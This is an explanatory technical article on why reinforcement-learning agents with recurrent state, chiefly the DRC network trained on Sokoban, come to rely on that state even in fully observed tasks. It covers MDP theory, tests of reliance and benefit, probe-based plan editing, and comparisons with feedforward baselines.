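# Why agents trained on fully observed tasks learn to rely on recurrent state

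## What is puzzling about memory in an agent that sees everything?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by reward. At each environment step, the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number as its reward. Over many millions of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In most current work, the agent is a neural network. A feedforward network computes each action from the current observation alone. A recurrent network also uses its recurrent state, which consists of some of its internal activations from the previous step.

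Designers usually add recurrence because the agent cannot see everything. A robot that has turned away from a door, for example, needs to remember the door to go back through it. But in a fully observed task, the current observation determines the distribution of future observations and rewards for every choice of actions, so a record of the past adds no information about them. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is the usual example, since a picture of the board shows every wall, box and target.

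Recurrent agents trained on Sokoban come to depend on their state even though they see the whole board. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) found that their trained agents solved more of the harder levels when given a few extra steps at the start during which their actions had no effect. Those steps only repeat a picture the agent has already received, so the improvement did not come from new information about the board.

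### Why the current state is enough

The standard model of a fully observed task is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(x,a,x')$ for going from state $x$ to state $x'$ by action $a$, transition probabilities $P(x,a,x')$, and a distribution over starting states. (Most texts write $s$ for the state of the environment. The letter $x$ stands for it here, because the work on recurrent agents uses $s$ for the network's own state.) The process is Markovian in that the current state and action fix the distribution of the next state, whatever came before. The aim is a large expected discounted return,

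$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(x_t,a_t,x_{t+1})\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes a reward worth less the later it comes.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, which in general maps the whole history $(x_0,a_0,\dots,x_t)$ to a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless policy (Grand-Clément's term is "stationary") uses only $x_t$. A recurrent policy keeps a summary, updates it by a fixed rule $s_t=g(s_{t-1},x_t)$, and draws its action from a distribution that depends on $s_t$. The summary may preserve much of the history or none of it. For memories of a fixed finite size, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) treats such a policy as a memoryless policy over pairs of environment state and memory state. On that view, a recurrent agent is a memoryless agent in a larger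 environment that includes the agent's own network.

The classical result is that a finite process with discounted return has an optimal policy which is memoryless and deterministic, and which is the best available from every starting state at once. It is an old result: Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, credited Howard's book of 1960 with solving the discounted case. The proof that Grand-Clément gives is short enough to follow in words. It starts from the Bellman equation,

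$$v(x)=\max_{a}\sum_{x'}P(x,a,x')\,\big[r(x,a,x')+\gamma\,v(x')\big].$$

Applying the right-hand side to any two candidate functions shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its original size, so exactly one function $v^*$ solves the equation. A policy $\pi^*$ that chooses an action attaining the maximum in each state has value $v^*$.

Suppose another policy, with any amount of memory, acts for one step from $x_t$ and then receives $v^*(x_{t+1})$ as a final reward. Its history can affect only its action probabilities, because the reward for the step and the next state depend only on $x_t$ and $a_t$. Its expected return is therefore an average, over actions, of the sum in the Bellman equation, which cannot exceed the maximum, $v^*(x_t)$. Repeating the argument over more steps keeps the total at or below $v^*(x_0)$ while the weight of the final reward shrinks towards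 zero, so memory cannot improve on $\pi^*$.

Full observation does all the work in this argument. Where the observation hides part of the state, the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory; *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) cites a maze example of Littman's from 1994. (The loss is often smaller in practice. In 60% of that paper's test instances the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best one with memory.)

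### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a good memoryless policy exists, in the form of a table with one action for each state, but it puts no limit on the computation needed to find each action. The textbook method, value iteration, repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all states, and the number of operations in each sweep is on the order of the number of states squared times the number of actions. A Sokoban board with 64 open squares, four boxes and one player has about 38 million arrangements for a single layout of walls, and training uses hundreds of thousands of layouts. A network of ordinary size does not store such a table, so it has to compute the action when it receives the picture, using a fixed number of layers.

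The picture therefore contains enough information to determine the best push, but a network with nine layers may be unable to finish the calculation that finds it before it has to move. In that case, a half-finished result from an earlier step is useful. It contains no new information about the board, since it was computed from pictures the agent has already received, but the agent does not have time to recompute it from the current picture.

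The theorem also does not guarantee that a learning algorithm, which improves its policy in small steps, will reach $\pi^*$ or avoid using memory on the way. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) shows how the policies an agent passes through during training can differ from the optimal one. The paper adds "thought actions" to a Markov decision process. These actions change an internal thought state, earn no reward and leave the environment unchanged. If rewards are non-negative and some positive reward is always reachable, an optimal policy never takes them, because a policy that thinks for $k$ steps and then acts gets only $\gamma^k$ times the value of acting that way immediately.

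In the toy example, an agent with two thought states moves along a corridor of ten positions. Its initial policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of policy improvement, the agent switches thought state first and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it no longer switches when it is near the goal, and after ten it never switches. Thinking was useful early on because it gave the agent access to a better policy that was already present, but discounting eventually removed the thinking step.

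The pressure that removed thinking from the corridor probably does not apply to recurrent state. A thought action uses up a time step, but carry-over, the passing of recurrent state from one environment step to the next, takes no extra time and does not reduce reward. An agent that learns to use the state early in training could therefore keep using it.

Even an optimal agent may use memory. Grand-Clément warns against speaking of "the" optimal policy, since any policy that always picks among the maximising actions is optimal, including one that uses its history to choose among them. In Sokoban, two boxes can often be pushed to their targets in either order in the same number of moves, so an agent that remembers which box it chose and sticks to it does no worse. An agent can therefore rely on its state without benefiting from it. Removing the state would make the agent perform worse, even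 though it performs no better than an otherwise identical agent trained without carrying state between steps.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right on a grid of floor and wall. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The level ends when every box is on a target. Because the player cannot pull boxes, some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner that is not a target stays there, and the level can no longer be solved. A box that reaches its target too early can also block the others, so taking the nearest reward first can be a mistake. On boards of unbounded size the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, and no fast method is known for solving it in general.

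Guez and colleagues released the set of levels that most later work uses. Each is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets, and the outer ring is always wall, which leaves 8×8 squares for play. The agent earns 10 points for completing the level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off again. Each step also carries a small penalty. Guez and colleagues give it as 0.01, but *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), which replicates and analyzes the same agent, gives it as 0.1. A 30-step solution, the median length for the standard training levels, earns 11 points before discounting at the higher penalty and 13.7 at the lower one. The difference matters for any argument about wasted moves, because a ten-step detour loses a full point at the higher penalty but only a tenth of a point at the lower one.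 Episodes stop after 120 steps, though during training Taufeeque and colleagues drew the limit at random between 91 and 120 to keep the returns of different episodes from being correlated.

Guez and colleagues made Sokoban levels in three grades of difficulty. The easy, or unfiltered, set has 900,000 training levels straight from a random generator. For the medium set, they trained a small recurrent agent and made it memoryless by resetting its state at every step. This agent solved around 95% of the easy levels. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts. The 3,332 hard levels are ones that a larger agent, with its memory intact, failed to solve in ten attempts. A decent convolutional network can therefore solve most ordinary Sokoban levels without memory. The medium levels were selected because a memoryless agent failed them, which somewhat inflates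 any advantage that memory shows on them.

### The DRC agent

The agent in most of these experiments is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues designed as a general network with no built-in planning procedure. At each environment step, an encoder of two convolutional layers turns the picture $x_t$ into a tensor $i_t$, a 10×10 grid with 32 numbers at each square. A convolution computes each square's new values from a small neighbourhood around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

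The encoded picture then enters a stack of $D$ ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory cell and gates that control what enters and leaves it; a ConvLSTM has such cells at every square of the grid and computes the gates by convolution. Layer $d$ holds a cell state $c_d$ and an output $h_d$. At update $n$ it computes a forget gate $F$, an input gate $I$ and an output gate $O$, all between 0 and 1, along with candidate values $z$. It computes them from the encoded picture, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. Then

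$$c_d^{\,n}=F\odot c_d^{\,n-1}+I\odot\tanh(z),\qquad h_d^{\,n}=O\odot\tanh(c_d^{\,n}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With $F$ near 1 and $I$ near 0 a number stays in the cell unchanged for as long as the gates stay that way.

One pass up the stack is a tick. Write $f_\theta$ for a tick, with $\theta$ for the weights, and $s=(c_1,\dots,c_D,h_1,\dots,h_D)$ for the whole recurrent state. The network runs $N$ ticks in every environment step, starting from the state that the previous step left behind:

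$$s_t=\underbrace{f_\theta(f_\theta(\dots f_\theta(}_{N\ \text{times}}s_{t-1},i_t)\dots,i_t),i_t).$$

A DRC($D$,$N$) agent has $D$ layers and runs them for $N$ ticks before each move. Each layer has its own weights and uses the same ones at every tick. The best-studied agent, DRC(3,3), therefore performs nine layer computations in sequence before each move. It carries 19,200 numbers forward to the next move, 64 for each of 100 squares in each of three layers. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has about 1.29 million weights.

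The network has extra connections that help information travel across the board. A 3×3 filter moves information only one square per application, so each layer also receives the average and the maximum of its own previous output over the whole board. The top layer's output goes back into the bottom layer at the next tick. Guez and colleagues removed these additions one at a time and found slower early learning or more variable results, but no single addition was essential.

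After the last tick, the network combines the top layer's output $h_D$ with the encoded picture, flattens the result and passes it through a hidden layer of 256 units. A policy head uses this layer's output to compute a probability for each move, and a value head uses it to estimate the discounted reward still to come. Replacing $s_{t-1}$ with a blank state at every step makes the agent memoryless. The ticks within a step still run, and the weights don't need to change.

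### How training reaches the recurrent state

Guez and colleagues trained the agent with an actor-critic method, in which the policy head is the actor and the value head the critic. After the agent takes action $a_t$, the algorithm compares the return that followed, $g_t$, with the critic's estimate, and moves the weights in the direction

$$\big(g_t-v_\theta(x_0,\dots,x_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_0,\dots,x_t).$$

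Training makes an action more probable if the outcome was better than the critic's prediction, and less probable if it was worse. The critic learns to predict $g_t$ at the same time. The return is truncated, so it adds up the rewards over a short stretch of play and uses the critic's estimate for the rest. V-trace corrects for the moves having been produced by slightly older weights, and a small bonus for randomness keeps the agent from settling on one action too soon.

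The policy depends on past pictures only through $s_t$, and $s_t$ depends on the weights twice over, directly and through the state before it:

$$\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}}\,\frac{ds_{t-1}}{d\theta}.$$

Backpropagation through time follows this recursion backwards. The contribution of an earlier step $k$ to the gradient for the action at step $t$ is

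$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(a_t)}{\partial s_t}\Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{t}\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial s_{j-1}}\Big)\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial\theta},$$

so a good move at step $t$ strengthens whatever computation at step $k$ helped to produce it. In both the original work and the replication the recursion runs over segments of 20 steps and treats the state at the start of a segment as a constant. For DRC(3,3) that is a chain of up to 180 layer applications. A computation gets no direct credit for moves beyond the end of its segment, and a typical solution is half as long again as a segment. The state itself does cross the boundary, though, so a way of using it that training established over short spans can go on working over longer ones.

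No term in these formulas penalises the use of $s_{t-1}$. The gradient increases the weights that read the old state when doing so raises the return, but does not systematically remove them when it makes no difference.

Four things could explain why agents come to depend on recurrent state in a fully observed task. Carrying state over may add serial depth, the number of layer applications in sequence, when nine are too few to work out a long solution. It may also save computation through amortisation, since an agent that found a plan early can follow it later without deriving it again. Using the same weights at every tick and every step may make a repeated procedure easier to learn than one spread over separate layers, even when the agent has enough depth. Noise in training, from randomly drawn actions and rough gradient estimates, may favour an agent that keeps a decision over one that remakes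 it at each step.

On two rival accounts, there is little to explain. The task may not be fully observed, for example because the agent can't see how many steps remain before the time limit. The recurrent state would then supply the missing information, as it does in any partially observed task. Or the agent may use its state without benefiting from it, because the recurrent connection was there from the start and training never removed it.

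## How is reliance on recurrent state measured, and what do the measurements show?

An agent can rely on its recurrent state without benefiting from it, so reliance and benefit need separate measurements. Measuring benefit takes two trained agents rather than the one needed to measure reliance.

Let $J_{\text{carry}}$ be the average return of an agent trained and tested with carry-over. Let $J_{\text{cut}}$ be the return of the same weights when an experimenter removes or alters the state at test time, and $J_{\text{none}}$ the return of an agent trained and tested without carry-over. Then

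$$\text{reliance}=J_{\text{carry}}-J_{\text{cut}},\qquad \text{benefit}=J_{\text{carry}}-J_{\text{none}},$$

and reliance exceeds benefit by $J_{\text{none}}-J_{\text{cut}}$. That difference compares two agents that both act without memory, only one of which could adapt to this in training. The adapted agent will usually do better, so reliance will usually be the larger number. A large drop at test time can therefore go with a small benefit, or with none.

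In an invented example, a corridor has seven squares, numbered from −3 to 3, with a goal at each end. The agent starts on square 0 and sees which square it is on. Reaching either goal adds 1 point, each step subtracts 0.1, and there is no discounting. An agent trained with carry-over learned to keep one number, $m$, which starts at 0. When $m$ is 0, the agent picks left or right with equal probability, stores −1 for left or 1 for right, and moves that way. After that it follows the stored number. A second agent, trained without carry-over, learned to go left from every square. Both agents reach a goal in three steps and earn 0.7, the best possible return.

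If the experimenter resets $m$ to 0 before every step, the first agent flips a new coin on each square and so walks randomly. A random walk from the middle takes nine steps on average to reach an end (the square of the distance), so the average return falls to 0.1. The agent's reliance is 0.6 and its benefit is zero.

Conversely, memory might help an agent find a good policy early in training and then stop being used, as the thought actions did in Hanna and Corrado's corridor. Removing the state from the trained agent would then not reduce its performance, even if training without it would have produced a worse policy.

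### What each test can establish

The simplest test of reliance, used in the example, is to reset the recurrent state to its initial value before every step. This removes everything the agent carried over from earlier steps, so the drop in return measures how much that agent's return depended on the carried state as a whole. The test does not show which part of the state mattered.

Resetting the recurrent state has the advantage that the agent already encounters the blank state at the first step of every episode. In Sokoban, it is also fairly ordinary for the blank state to occur with the current board, because any position partway through a level is itself a legal level, so after a reset the agent is in effect taking the first step of a new puzzle.

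That is also when the agent is least prepared. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded the first five steps of each episode from their probe data because the agent's plan was still forming. A network trained to act well from a blank state might do much better than one that normally has several steps to prepare, so $J_{\text{cut}}$ is a poor estimate of $J_{\text{none}}$.

Loops can exaggerate the drop further. Sokoban is deterministic, so an agent with no memory that always takes its most probable action will repeat itself forever once it returns to an earlier board. DRC agents sometimes pace, moving in a cycle without touching a box, but they eventually stop if their memory is intact. Without memory, a single such cycle would last until the time limit, and the agent would fail the level. Sampling actions from the policy lets the agent escape the cycle, so it makes sense to run a reset test both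 with sampled actions and with the most probable ones.

Another option is to replace the state with its average over many episodes. This keeps what the episodes have in common, such as the usual level of activity in each channel, and removes what is specific to the current one. If the agent still plays well, it does not need the episode-specific content. If it plays worse, the cause is less clear, because the average itself may disrupt the network. In the corridor, the average of 1 and −1 is the blank state, which the agent can handle. In a large network, the average of a state that encodes "push this box left" and one that encodes "push it right" may be a state the network never produces, and the layers that take it as input may respond erratically. One check is to make the same replacement on boards where memory should hardly matter, such as those one push from completion. If the agent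 fails there too, the replacement itself is causing problems.

Swapping states between episodes avoids artificial averages because the agent produced every swapped state, but each one comes from a different board. If an agent in the corridor has reached square 1 on its way right and receives the state of an agent going left, it turns round and needs four more steps instead of two. In Sokoban, the swapped state may encode walls and boxes that are not there. The drop in performance then includes the harm from wrong content, which can be greater than the harm from losing the right content.

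Full observation allows a cleaner swap of recurrent states, because two episodes on the same level sometimes reach the same board by different routes. Exchanging their states at that point leaves the agent with the same information about the task, so any change in its later moves must come from earlier results or choices carried in the state. Even this swap measures only whether the agent relies on its state, not whether it benefits. The swap would also make the corridor agent reverse direction, though that agent gains nothing from its memory.

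The most specific test is to edit the recurrent state along a direction given by a linear probe. The probe computes a score for some quantity, such as which way a box will move, as a weighted sum of activations. The experimenter changes the activations to raise or lower that score and checks whether the agent acts accordingly. A predicted change in behavior is much better evidence than a general decline in performance, because most kinds of damage would not make an agent carry out one particular alternative plan.

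A probe can read a plan from a network that carries no state between steps, so a readable plan does not show that a network relies on carried state. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which is a feedforward network, and a probe predicted its future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, against 86.4% for DRC(3,3). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds).

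### Editing plans in Sokoban agents

In the DRC(3,3) experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes that read the 192 state values at one square of the board. For a probe with weight vector $p$ and state values $s$, they applied the smallest change that raises the score $p\cdot s$ to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$s'=s+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^{2}}\max(0,\ \alpha-p\cdot s).$$

If the score is already high enough, the state does not change. For the direction probes, they also set the scores of the competing classes to zero. They searched for the best value of $\alpha$, because weak edits could fail to change the agent's behaviour and strong ones could make it move at random. The tests used about 24,000 data points from play on standard levels.

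| Quantity edited | Probe F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect is the share of edits after which the agent acted accordingly. Edits to a box's predicted direction worked about half the time, while edits to the next box and the next target worked about one time in twenty. The result for box direction is therefore unlikely to be one that any large change to the state would produce. A probe can read the next box slightly better than it can read the agent's own direction, so a quantity can be easy to read from the state even when an edit along the probe's direction has almost no effect.

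The best-case column counts an edit as a success if any of the three alternative directions for a box worked without an obvious deadlock, such as pushing the box against a wall when it later has to come away from it. Taufeeque and colleagues used this measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would lead to such deadlocks. But three independent tries at the average rates would succeed at least once in about 87%, 20%, 16% and 13% of cases, which is close to the figures in the column. Most of the increase over the average rates could therefore come from having three tries, so the 49.3% average is the better summary of how strongly the edit controls the agent.

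Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether editing an agent's cell values could redirect it over a whole episode. Their DRC(3,3) had trained for 250 million steps, about an eighth as long as the agent above, and solved 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels. Each probe uses the 32 cell values of one layer at one square to assign that square to one of five classes: up, down, left, right or never. One set of probes predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and another predicts the direction in which a box will next leave it. To edit a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weight vector for the desired class to the cell values there.

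They built two kinds of levels, 25 of each, and made eight versions of every level by rotation and reflection, for 200 of each kind. In the agent-shortcut levels, a short route and a long route both lead to the region with the boxes. In the box-shortcut levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the fourth can reach its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

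At every step, Bush and colleagues added the "never" vector to squares along the short route. They also added a direction vector to the square at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had passed it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors from untrained probes with random weights, scaled to a similar length.

| Levels and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
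| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-shortcut, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-shortcut, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-shortcut, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-shortcut, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. In the agent-shortcut levels, their success rates varied so much among the five random probes (standard deviation 33 to 38 points) that at least one must have worked on most levels in some layers. Perhaps almost any large disturbance along the short path is enough to stop the agent from taking it. If so, the agent does what the hypothesis predicts but for a different reason, which is how an unfamiliar state can mislead. The trained vectors still did better than the random ones in every layer, and the layer 3 result for boxes (80.6% against 4.1%) is hard to explain as a general disturbance.

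Edits that improve play are even stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues made another 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but blocks access to a second box and target at the far end. The agent solved none of these levels unaided, but it solved most of them when given thinking steps first. Adding the agent vector for stepping into the corridor, or the box vector for pushing the box aside, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. Random edits could occasionally do the same by preventing the bad push. In layer 2, the box vectors did no better than random ones, but the agent vectors were highly successful.

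Edits to the agent's own direction worked more than 90% of the time for Bush and colleagues but 7.1% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues, whose test was very different. Bush and colleagues repeatedly edited a whole path, in levels where both paths led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, in the middle of difficult levels where the agent's route has to fit the pushes it is about to make. They concluded that the agent follows its plan for the boxes first and uses the plan for its own movements where the boxes leave it a choice, which would explain both results.

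### Do the edits last after the editing stops?

Editing certain activations at every step shows that they steer the agent's moves, but not that the agent uses what it carried from earlier steps, because the experimenter supplies the content again each time. Editing the hidden layers at every step might also redirect a feedforward network, which carries nothing between steps. To test carry-over, experimenters have to stop editing and check whether the earlier edits still affect the agent's moves.

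There is less evidence on this. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one box and two equally good paths for the agent. Without intervention, the agent took three steps to the right, came back to the start and then went left. When they edited its direction on the first step only, it followed the path they had chosen without turning back, whichever side that was. The edit's effect lasted beyond that step, so the recurrent state must have carried it.

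The outcome was different in a nearly empty level, where Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's state to steer a box along a roundabout route. The agent followed that route for four steps, but when the editing stopped, it found a shorter route and took it on the fifth. This usually happened when the planted plan was bad. The agent seems to keep a choice between equally good options but to correct a poor plan using the current observation. The researchers also suggest that the old plan may have returned because they edited only the current square of the box, target or agent, and the rest of the state still held that plan.

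Bush and colleagues obtained related evidence without altering the recurrent state, by removing a wall partway through an episode to open a shorter route for a box. In three of their five published examples, the agent's decoded plan switched to the new route. In the other two, it kept the old one. A memoryless agent would keep the old route only if it would also have planned that route on a board that never had the wall. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops searching. Walls never disappear in training, so training would not have taught the agent to check for such a change. Resetting the state might have helped in those two examples, since a blank state contains no old plan.

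All these experiments alter the state or the board. None of the main experiments in the two papers simply resets a trained DRC agent's state at test time, so they don't show how many fewer levels the agent would solve without carry-over. Guez and colleagues selected the medium levels using an agent whose state was reset, but it was also reset during training, so its results are evidence about the benefit of carry-over rather than about how much an agent trained with carry-over relies on it.

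### A reset in robot control

There is a published reset experiment on a different kind of recurrent agent. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control*, Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues (2025) trained controllers that each moved 100 simulated robots of different shapes, then tested them on 70 robots with body plans absent from training. Each controller runs a small LSTM for every limb, using the same weights for all limbs. A transformer network then combines the outputs, so that each limb's result can influence the others.

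The reset test set the agents' hidden states to zero at each of the first 100 steps of episodes that can last 1,000. The agents moved poorly during those steps, but once they could keep their state, they recovered to the same reward per step as agents whose state was never reset. Their weights could therefore still produce normal performance, and the missing state caused the poor movement. Engwegen and colleagues conclude that the hidden states carry crucial information.

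In the same paper, Engwegen and colleagues also measured the benefit of the LSTM by training versions with and without it. On the 100 training robots, the recurrent versions did at least as well as their memoryless counterparts. On the unseen robots, the stronger recurrent version clearly beat both memoryless ones in all four test environments. It had about 6% more weights, but when the researchers enlarged the memoryless versions by a similar amount, some training runs became unstable and the rest did no better.

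These tasks are not fully observed, though. The agent observes the position, speed, mass and shape of each limb, but not which limbs are connected or how strongly one limb's movement affects another. For a single robot these facts never change, so the agent can learn them in its weights during training. With an unfamiliar robot, it has to infer them from how the body responds. Some of the drop in performance after the reset probably comes from losing this inferred information, whereas Sokoban has no such hidden information to lose.

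A zeroed state is also further from the training data here than it would be in Sokoban. The state is normally zero only at the start of an episode, when the robot is in its starting pose, so the controller was rarely trained on a zero state with the robot in mid-stride.

Engwegen and colleagues argue that any information inferred from history must concern the robot's hidden properties, because the physical state is otherwise visible. That may be right about information, but a recurrent state can also hold the results of earlier computation. A reset removes both, so their experiment cannot separate the two. A fully observed task has no hidden properties to infer, so a drop in performance after a reset would have to come from losing earlier computation, losing a choice the agent had already made, or the blank state being unfamiliar to the agent.

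## How do recurrent agents compare with feedforward agents of the same size?

Researchers measure the benefit of recurrence by comparing a trained recurrent agent with a trained feedforward agent, so the result also depends on any other differences between the two. They usually choose agents of the same size, but two networks can be the same size in one respect and very different in another.

### What "the same size" can mean

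The most common measure of size is the number of weights, also called parameters. Two agents can also match in compute (the arithmetic they do before each move), in serial depth per step or in training data.

DRC(3,3) can't match an ordinary convolutional neural network (CNN) in weights, arithmetic and depth all at once, because it applies each layer's weights three times before every move. A CNN with the same number of convolutional weights applies them once, so it does roughly a third of the arithmetic. Adding layers until the arithmetic is equal gives the CNN far more weights and more depth.

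The table below compares two DRC agents with the two main feedforward baselines. Guez and colleagues trained the CNN, and the other three networks have the sizes that Taufeeque and colleagues used in their replication. The ResNet, or residual network, is a CNN in which some layers add their output to their input, which makes a deep network easier to train. The multiplication counts are estimates based on the published layer sizes.

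| Network | All weights | Convolutional weights | Multiplications per move | Convolutions in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRC(3,3) | 1.29 million | 0.46 million | 136 million | 11 |
| CNN | 2.09 million | 0.45 million | 48 million | 9 |
| ResNet | 3.07 million | 1.43 million | 144 million | 27 |
| DRC(1,1) | 0.99 million | 0.17 million | 17 million | 3 |

Nearly all the other weights are in the hidden layer of 256 units that takes the flattened board as input. The CNN has about the same depth and number of convolutional weights as DRC(3,3), but does about a third of the arithmetic. The ResNet does about as much arithmetic as DRC(3,3), but has three times the convolutional weights and more than twice the depth. If DRC(3,3) outperforms both, doing less arithmetic could explain the CNN's worse performance but not the ResNet's.

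Training data are hard to match between agents because each reinforcement-learning agent produces its own. Two agents can train for the same number of steps on the same levels and still see different boards. The faster learner sees nearly finished levels more often, while the slower one more often sees boards it has already made unsolvable.

The cleanest comparison keeps the recurrent network and resets its state at every step, in training as well as in testing. The agents with and without carry-over then have identical weights, arithmetic and depth per step. Their total depth still differs, because a DRC(3,3) agent with carry-over has 90 layer updates contributing to its tenth move and the reset agent has nine. That difference is part of what carry-over provides. Removing it would mean giving the reset agent ten times as much computation at that step, so the agents would no longer match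 in compute.

### The original Sokoban results

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and several other networks on the unfiltered levels and tested them on levels not used in training. The table gives the share of test levels solved and the weight counts as originally published.

| Network | Published weights | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRC(3,3) | 2.04 million | 80% | 99% |
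| ResNet | 52.6 million | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | 2.09 million | 25% | 92% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | 2.15 million | 5% | 74% |

The gap is largest early in training, when DRC(3,3) solves more than three times as many levels as the CNN. After a billion steps, every agent except the flat LSTM solves more than 90% of levels. DRC(3,3) fails on 1%, the ResNet on 4% and the CNN on 8%.

Like the DRC, the flat LSTM has a recurrent state, three layers and three ticks per step, but it performs much worse than the memoryless CNN, so recurrence alone is not enough to outperform a feedforward agent. The flat LSTM differs from the DRC in how it represents the board. A fully connected layer compresses the encoded picture from 3,200 numbers to 200, and each LSTM layer has 200 units that are not tied to positions on the grid. A convolutional network can learn how to push a box along a wall once and apply it anywhere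 on the board, whereas the flat network has to learn it separately for each place.

Guez and colleagues did not include a second flat network with the same compression but no carried state, so this comparison doesn't show how much recurrence contributes to a flat network.

Some of the published weight counts are wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt the networks and got very different totals (1.29 million for DRC(3,3) and 3.07 million for the ResNet). They report that Guez and colleagues privately confirmed that some of the published numbers were typos, but they don't say which. The ResNet's 52.6 million is almost certainly one of them, since the layer sizes that Guez and colleagues list add up to about 3 million. The CNN's layer sizes add up exactly to its published total.

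If the figure of 2.04 million weights for DRC(3,3) is also an error, the CNN had about 60% more weights than the recurrent agent that beat it, rather than nearly the same number. This would strengthen the case that DRC(3,3) did not win by having more weights, though it still did far more arithmetic per move.

### Other puzzles

Guez and colleagues also compared DRC(3,3) with feedforward networks in two other fully observed tasks. In Gridworld, the agent must reach a goal on a 32×32 grid without stepping on an obstacle. DRC(3,3), with 4.35 million weights, solved 30% of levels after a million steps and 99% after ten million. A CNN with 5.16 million weights, which the researchers describe as having similar computational capacity, solved 3% and 90% at the same points.

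In Boxworld, the agent collects coloured keys to open boxes of the same colour until it reaches a target, and using a key on the wrong box can leave it stuck. After 200 million steps, DRC(3,3), with 3.62 million weights, solved about 80% of levels, while the best ResNet, with 3.81 million, solved about 50%. Several kinds of network eventually solved nearly every level, so the recurrent agent's main advantage was that it learned faster.

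Fast learning is weak evidence for memory, though. The fastest early learner in Gridworld was a value iteration network, which repeats a learned version of the Bellman update within each step and carries nothing to the next. With about 20,000 weights, it solved 80% of levels after a million steps and 97% after ten million. In Sokoban, a network of the same design reached only 56%. A memoryless network can therefore learn faster than a recurrent one when its structure suits the task. The DRC's early lead over a CNN might likewise come from another part of its structure, such as using the same weights at every tick, rather than from carrying state between steps.

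### The replication

Taufeeque and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and the ResNet for 2 billion steps on the unfiltered levels, after tuning the training settings on both networks. They tested the agents on unseen levels from the same source and on the medium levels, which neither had trained on.

| Training steps | Unfiltered, DRC(3,3) | Unfiltered, ResNet | Medium, DRC(3,3) | Medium, ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
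| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

On the unfiltered levels, the ResNet took one billion steps to match DRC(3,3)'s success rate at 100 million steps, and two billion to match its rate at 500 million. Bush and colleagues' DRC(3,3) had a success rate of 97.3% after 250 million steps, which is between those at the replication's first two checkpoints.

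The gap between the recurrent and feedforward agents narrows from 7.6 to 1.4 percentage points on the unfiltered levels, and from 29.3 to 17.2 on the medium levels, between the first and last checkpoints. These runs don't show whether more training would have narrowed it further, because the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by the end. At the last checkpoint, DRC(3,3) led in average return by 0.23 on the unfiltered levels and 3.36 on the medium levels.

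The small final gap on the unfiltered levels is uncertain. The test set has 1,000 levels, so the last row is about 7 failures against 21. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained five copies of each network, and the table shows results for one chosen copy of each. The medium set has 50,000 levels, so random variation in which levels were chosen matters much less there, but the comparison still uses only one training run per network.

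### Does depth within a step explain the gap?

The ResNet has nine blocks. Each contains one convolution followed by two smaller units with one convolution each, which makes 27 convolutions in sequence. The weight count confirms this, since 27 convolutions of the stated sizes plus the output layers have exactly the published 3,068,421 weights. DRC(3,3) does nine ConvLSTM updates per step, or eleven convolutions in sequence counting the two in its encoder.

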